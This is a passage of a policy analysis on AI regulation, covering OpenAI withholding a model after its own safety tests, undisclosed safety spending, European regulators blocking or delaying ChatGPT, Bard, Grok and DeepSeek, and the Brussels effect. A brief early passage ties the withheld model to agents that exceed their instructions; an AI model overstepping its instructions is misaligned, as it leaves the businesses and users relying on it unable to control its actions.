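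The way OpenAI shelved the model supports its explanation. It held the model back everywhere, whereas unclear European law would more naturally have delayed the launch only in Europe. It also learned what it needed from its own tests, without waiting for a ruling or a vote. This suggests that a developer may accept a costly delay for safety even when no regulator has asked for one.

Law may still have contributed to the decision. News of it came on 28 September, during California's investigation and two days before Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI. SB 53 also requires the company to follow its published framework, so releasing a model that failed the framework's requirements could have broken the law. OpenAI had commercial reasons for caution too, since businesses will not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. It is hard to tell from one decision how much each motive mattered.

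Spending data would help, but no major developer publishes a full account of what it spends on safety. The EU code asks signatories to give risk management "appropriate" resources but doesn't require them to publish the amount, and SB 53 doesn't require spending figures. Developers occasionally promise resources for safety, but such promises don't show what they actually spend. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling highly capable AI. *Fortune* reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received that much.

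Even if developers reported their safety spending honestly, the figures would be hard to compare. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests is clearly a safety measure, but training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. One developer might count all of that training as safety spending, while another might count none of it. Nobody can therefore say whether unclear law has raised or lowered total safety investment in frontier AI. To find out, a regulator could ask each developer to report the staff, computing power and outside contracts it devotes to safety each quarter, using common definitions. The regulator could then compare the figures from before and after a rule became clear.

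## Whether delayed access to a market changes developers' practices

Developers keep their total spending on safety private, but some of the changes they make to enter or re-enter a market are public. Since 2023, data protection authorities in Italy and Ireland have stopped or held up several AI services, and some of the companies changed their products soon afterwards. The order of events does not prove that losing access caused the changes, because AI companies revise their products constantly. Five tests make the link easier to judge:

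1. Did the company make the change after the block or delay began and before the service launched or returned?
2. Had the regulator asked for it?
3. Did it last?
4. Did it spread to users outside the region?
5. Did it make the model safer, or did it affect only notices and consent?

When a developer changes a practice while access to a market is delayed, the timing of the change and any request from the regulator are evidence about what caused it. Whether the change lasted and spread helps show how much it mattered. The subject of the change also matters, because a company can explain its use of personal data perfectly and still sell a model that gives dangerous answers.

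### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation and on 30 March ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy the next day. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it, produced false information about them and did not check users' ages.

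OpenAI's managers spoke to the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete before ChatGPT could return. The table combines some of these measures. Its account of OpenAI's responses comes from the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

| Demand | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
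|---|---|---|
| Explain how training uses people's data, and show users the notice before they register | 30 April | Published a policy on training and linked to it from the login and registration pages |
| Let users and non-users object to training on their data | 30 April | Added online forms |
| Correct false information about people, or delete their data if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests by email or form, and continued its research on correction |
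| Stop using the contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Chose legitimate interests |
| Ask users their age | 30 April | Refused users who gave an age under 13, and asked teenagers to confirm a parent's consent |
| Plan a system for verifying ages | Plan by 31 May, start by 30 September | Chose an outside company, Yoti, on 29 September |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Gave a newspaper interview and bought newspaper space without agreeing the content first |

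OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the seven conditions, which had taken 17 days, and ChatGPT returned that day. The two remaining measures, age checks and a national campaign, went less smoothly. The Garante complained in May that OpenAI had not consulted it about the campaign, and in June it called the company's new proposals inadequate. OpenAI may have felt less pressure once ChatGPT was back, but these measures are also harder than adding a form.

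Clear instructions may have mattered as much as lost access. For the first 12 days, OpenAI knew which GDPR principles the Garante thought it had broken, but not what would satisfy the authority. Once the Garante listed the measures it required, OpenAI could assign the work and finish it before the deadline.

Nearly all of OpenAI's changes concerned notices, consent and age. The demand to correct false information was the one most directly about the model itself, and OpenAI did the least to meet it. A person could ask the company to delete data, but ChatGPT could still invent facts about other people. The age check was also weak, since a child could enter a false date of birth.

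OpenAI applied many of the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. This is unsurprising within the EU, where the same law applies in every member state. OpenAI also gave some of the new information to people outside Europe, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

The changes outlasted the Garante's case. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for training on users' data without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform people properly (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). PPC Land (2026) reported that the ruling was almost entirely procedural.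 The judge found that Italy had no right to decide the case, but did not clear OpenAI of the violations. In February 2024, during the investigation, OpenAI had made an Irish company responsible for its European users' data.

The court also annulled an order for a media campaign, according to WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026). But OpenAI had made its April 2023 changes in response to an earlier order, and it kept at least some of them after it began winning in court. In 2025, after the judge had suspended the fine, ChatGPT users could still opt out of having their conversations used for training.

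### What the ban did to programmers and companies

Because ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy without warning, economists could measure the effect by comparing Italians with people elsewhere in Europe. In an early study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) examined more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They found that Italian programmers' output, measured only by releases (finished versions of software that others can install), fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban. On an average day 2.4% of users published a release, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation.

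A year later, the two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and used broader measures of output. They compared the four working days before the ban with four working days after it, in Italy and in Austria, France and Spain, and found no significant effect on output overall. After the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their code. Before the ban, ChatGPT may have been distracting beginners or giving them faulty answers that they failed to notice. Italian users as a whole closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks on a project's list).

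Searches for tools that hide a user's location jumped after the ban, so some Italians probably kept using ChatGPT. They could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The results therefore describe a few days when one product from 2023 was harder to access. Losing access to today's agents, which can do far more of a programmer's work, would probably be more disruptive.

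Investors seem to have reacted more strongly than programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 Italian companies with similar ones in the rest of the EU and the UK. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian companies in the industries where ChatGPT could help most lost about 9% of their stock market value relative to the comparison companies. Small and young companies also did worse than large and old ones. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

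A 9% loss seems too large to be explained by four weeks without one tool, and the exposed companies' shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors may have remained unsure about privacy regulation. If so, the fall in share prices reflects fear of future bans as well as the cost of this one.

Their evidence on financial analysts is easier to interpret because they compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. The analysts in Italy published fewer earnings forecasts during the ban. The journal version, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues' *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), also reports that forecasts became less accurate and that the effect was stronger among analysts whose earlier reports suggested they had used AI.

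Italians lost access to ChatGPT and could complain to their own government. Within days, Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, said he hoped people could use it again as soon as possible. A regulator that blocks a popular service therefore comes under pressure as well as the company, and may settle for changes the company can make quickly.

### Google's Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the US and the UK in March 2023. In May it told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead EU regulator, that it planned to launch Bard in the EU in June. The regulator sent detailed questions and Google paused the launch, a spokesman told The Irish Times (2023). According to Gizmodo's *Google Delays Bard AI Launch in the EU Over Privacy Concerns*, the regulator thought Google had not provided enough information about privacy.

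By the time Bard reached the EU on 13 July, Google had explained more about how it used people's data and changed the controls it offered them. Users could opt out of some uses of their data, according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). Google also agreed to review the service and report to the regulator three months after launch.

The British regulator was also questioning Google at the time, although Bard had already been available in the UK for almost three months. On 15 June the ICO (2023) asked Google how it kept inaccurate personal data out of training, how many complaints it had received and whether it had assessed the likelihood of children using Bard. Google had until 6 July to answer. The two regulators have published too little about what they obtained to show whether delaying the launch gave the Irish regulator more influence.

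### European posts and Grok

X, the social network owned by Elon Musk, kept its access to the EU. From 7 May 2024 it used Europeans' public posts to train its AI model, Grok. The setting that allowed this was on by default, so users who objected had to find it and switch it off (Silicon Republic, *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order*, 2024).

In August Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order against X. The company agreed to stop using posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August (DPC, *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024). On 4 September X made the commitment permanent and the DPC ended the case (The Irish Times, *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*, 2024).

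X's commitment affected training more directly than anything OpenAI or Google had promised, but it covered only about three months of posts. It also protected privacy without necessarily making Grok's answers safer. It did not settle the wider question of X's use of European posts to train Grok, and the Irish regulator opened a new inquiry into that use in April 2025.

### DeepSeek in Italy

The Garante used the same power against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, with less success. It had asked the two companies behind the chatbot for information, and they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) called the answer entirely unsatisfactory and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data at once. *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) warned of criminal as well as financial penalties if they did not comply.

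OpenAI settled with the Garante within weeks, but DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek had little to lose in Italy and no office or staff there for the Garante to pursue. It had also published its models as open weights, so Italians could still use them through other companies.

A different Italian authority, the AGCM, later obtained some changes. The AGCM enforces competition and consumer law, and in June 2025 it began investigating whether DeepSeek properly warned users about hallucinations, false information that a model presents as fact. It closed the case in return for binding commitments, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026). DeepSeek had to put a permanent warning in Italian below the box where users type, according to GALA. The AGCM (2026) says the warnings are now in place and that DeepSeek also agreed to invest in reducing hallucinations, although current technology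 cannot prevent them completely.

That investment is the closest any of these companies came to promising a better model. The AGCM obtained it through an investigation that did not block the service, so it is not evidence that the Garante's block had an effect. The block may have made DeepSeek more willing to deal with Italian authorities, but the company could also have decided by mid-2025 that it wanted European customers.

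| Test | ChatGPT | Bard | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change between block and launch? | Yes, for the seven conditions | Yes, during the pause | No block; X changed while on sale | No known change in response to the block |
| Regulator had asked? | Yes, in detail | It asked questions; specific demands are not public | Yes, in court | The Garante asked for information; the AGCM later obtained commitments |
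| Lasted? | Partly; users could still opt out in 2025 | Unclear, though Google owed a later report | Yes on paper, for three months of posts | AGCM warnings in place in April 2026 |
| Spread beyond the region? | Across Europe, and some information further | Unclear | No, European posts only | The required warning was in Italian |
| Made the model safer? | Hardly; mainly notices, consent and age checks | No; notices and controls | No; privacy in training data | Possibly, if the promised investment reduces hallucinations |

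The poor results on the last test partly reflect which authorities were involved. Data protection law gives a regulator no general power to ask whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Meta's concessions over its European training plan mostly concerned notices and objections. By contrast, when the US government suspended Fable 5 over security, Anthropic added a safeguard before the model returned.

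### The Brussels effect

Europe's influence would be much greater if companies applied its rules outside Europe too. Companies that must follow a strict EU rule sometimes follow it worldwide, even though no other government requires them to, because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and described it at length in a 2020 book.

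Bradford gives five conditions. The market must be large enough that companies will not leave it. Its authorities must be able to enforce the rules, and its lawmakers must want stricter ones than other countries have. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers, rather than to investors' money, which can. Finally, making a separate version for the region must be impractical or too expensive.

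Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied this theory to the proposed AI Act. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. They tentatively expected both for parts of the Act, and thought the de facto effect especially likely for high-risk systems made by large US technology companies. The duties on those systems do not apply yet, so this prediction is untested.

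A company's choice also depends on how early in development the European version would have to differ. The company can add a warning to a finished product in one country at almost no cost, but a difference in training may require a second model.

In a hypothetical example, a developer's European business is worth 50 after compliance costs. It can leave Europe, maintain a separate European version or apply the European rule everywhere, and it chooses whichever option costs least.

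| European rule | Cost of leaving | Cost of a separate version | Cost of applying the rule everywhere | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a clearer notice | 50 | 2 | 1 | Apply it everywhere |
| Let non-users object to training | 50 | 2 | 10 | Separate version |
| Remove dangerous material from training data | 50 | 80 | 15 | Apply it everywhere |
| Remove all personal data from training data | 50 | 80 | 100 | Leave |

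Making a rule stricter can therefore end its influence abroad. The last two rules both require a change in training, and a second model would cost the same under either. The developer follows the milder rule worldwide but withdraws from Europe rather than comply with the stricter one.

The ChatGPT case roughly fits the first two rows. OpenAI gave people outside Europe some of the new information, but told the Garante that it had built the objection form for Europeans. The size of the market can be misleading here. OpenAI said the €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period in question, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. It probably hurried because of the rest of Europe. Bertomeu and colleagues report that authorities in France, Spain and Germany had announced their own investigations by 24 April.

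### Training a model and changing a local setting

A European rule about training may not spread to other regions, even though developers usually train one model for the whole world. X, for example, could meet its commitment by leaving European posts out of Grok's training data while still using everyone else's. Only Europeans then gain any privacy, although people in every country use the same model.

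Two of Bradford's other conditions are also only weakly met for model training. A developer can leave if European business is worth little to it, as Meta did when it excluded EU companies from its multimodal Llama models. Enforcement is also difficult, because an authority that wants to know what went into a model depends largely on the developer's records, whereas anyone can check a privacy notice by opening a website.

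The conditions hold better for testing a model and for safety measures built into its weights. If a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the EU, it has the results for every other market. If it then trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, keeping a less safe version for Americans would take extra work. A separate classifier, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, is easier to switch off by country. The AI Act's duties on the most powerful models could therefore spread further than the GDPR's rules on consent, provided the Commission enforces them and developers want to stay in the EU. The four cases offer no direct evidence of this, because none involved such a duty.

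Rules on notices, objection forms and age checks are easier to enforce, and users cannot move to avoid them, but companies can build separate regional versions for very little money. Companies will therefore often comply in the region and change nothing elsewhere. They can also confine a whole feature to some countries, as Apple has done with Siri AI. They are likely to extend a change worldwide only when doing so costs almost nothing or when customers elsewhere want it.

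### Changes the companies might have made anyway

OpenAI was already working on privacy before Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, records that the company first drafted its assessment of ChatGPT's privacy risks on 24 February 2023, five weeks before the ban. On 1 March, OpenAI stopped training on API customers' data unless they agreed to it, a change that businesses had good reason to want.

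It is also unclear whether Italy's ban on ChatGPT led to the privacy control that probably helped the most people outside Europe. On 25 April 2023 OpenAI let ChatGPT users everywhere turn off their chat history, which also kept new conversations out of training. Two weeks earlier the Garante had demanded a way for Italian users to refuse such training. But Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the feature came from months of work and was not a response to the ban. Her account is plausible because OpenAI released the feature worldwide, although the ban may have affected the release date.

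Her explanation fits the other changes less well. Customers were not asking OpenAI to replace one legal basis with another, and people who did not use ChatGPT could not put pressure on the company by cancelling subscriptions. Several of the changes also closely matched the Garante's list and came two days before its deadline. The ban probably brought forward some improvements that users wanted and caused others that mainly helped non-users.

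Google had planned to launch Bard in the EU in June, so it presumably considered the service ready by then. Changes it made during the pause are unlikely to have been part of that plan, though Google could have introduced them later anyway.

The objection is weakest for X, which had already shown what it would do without intervention. It turned the setting on by default and trained on Europeans' posts for about three months before the regulator went to court. X gave up those posts within days of appearing in court, and Europeans kept access to the service throughout.
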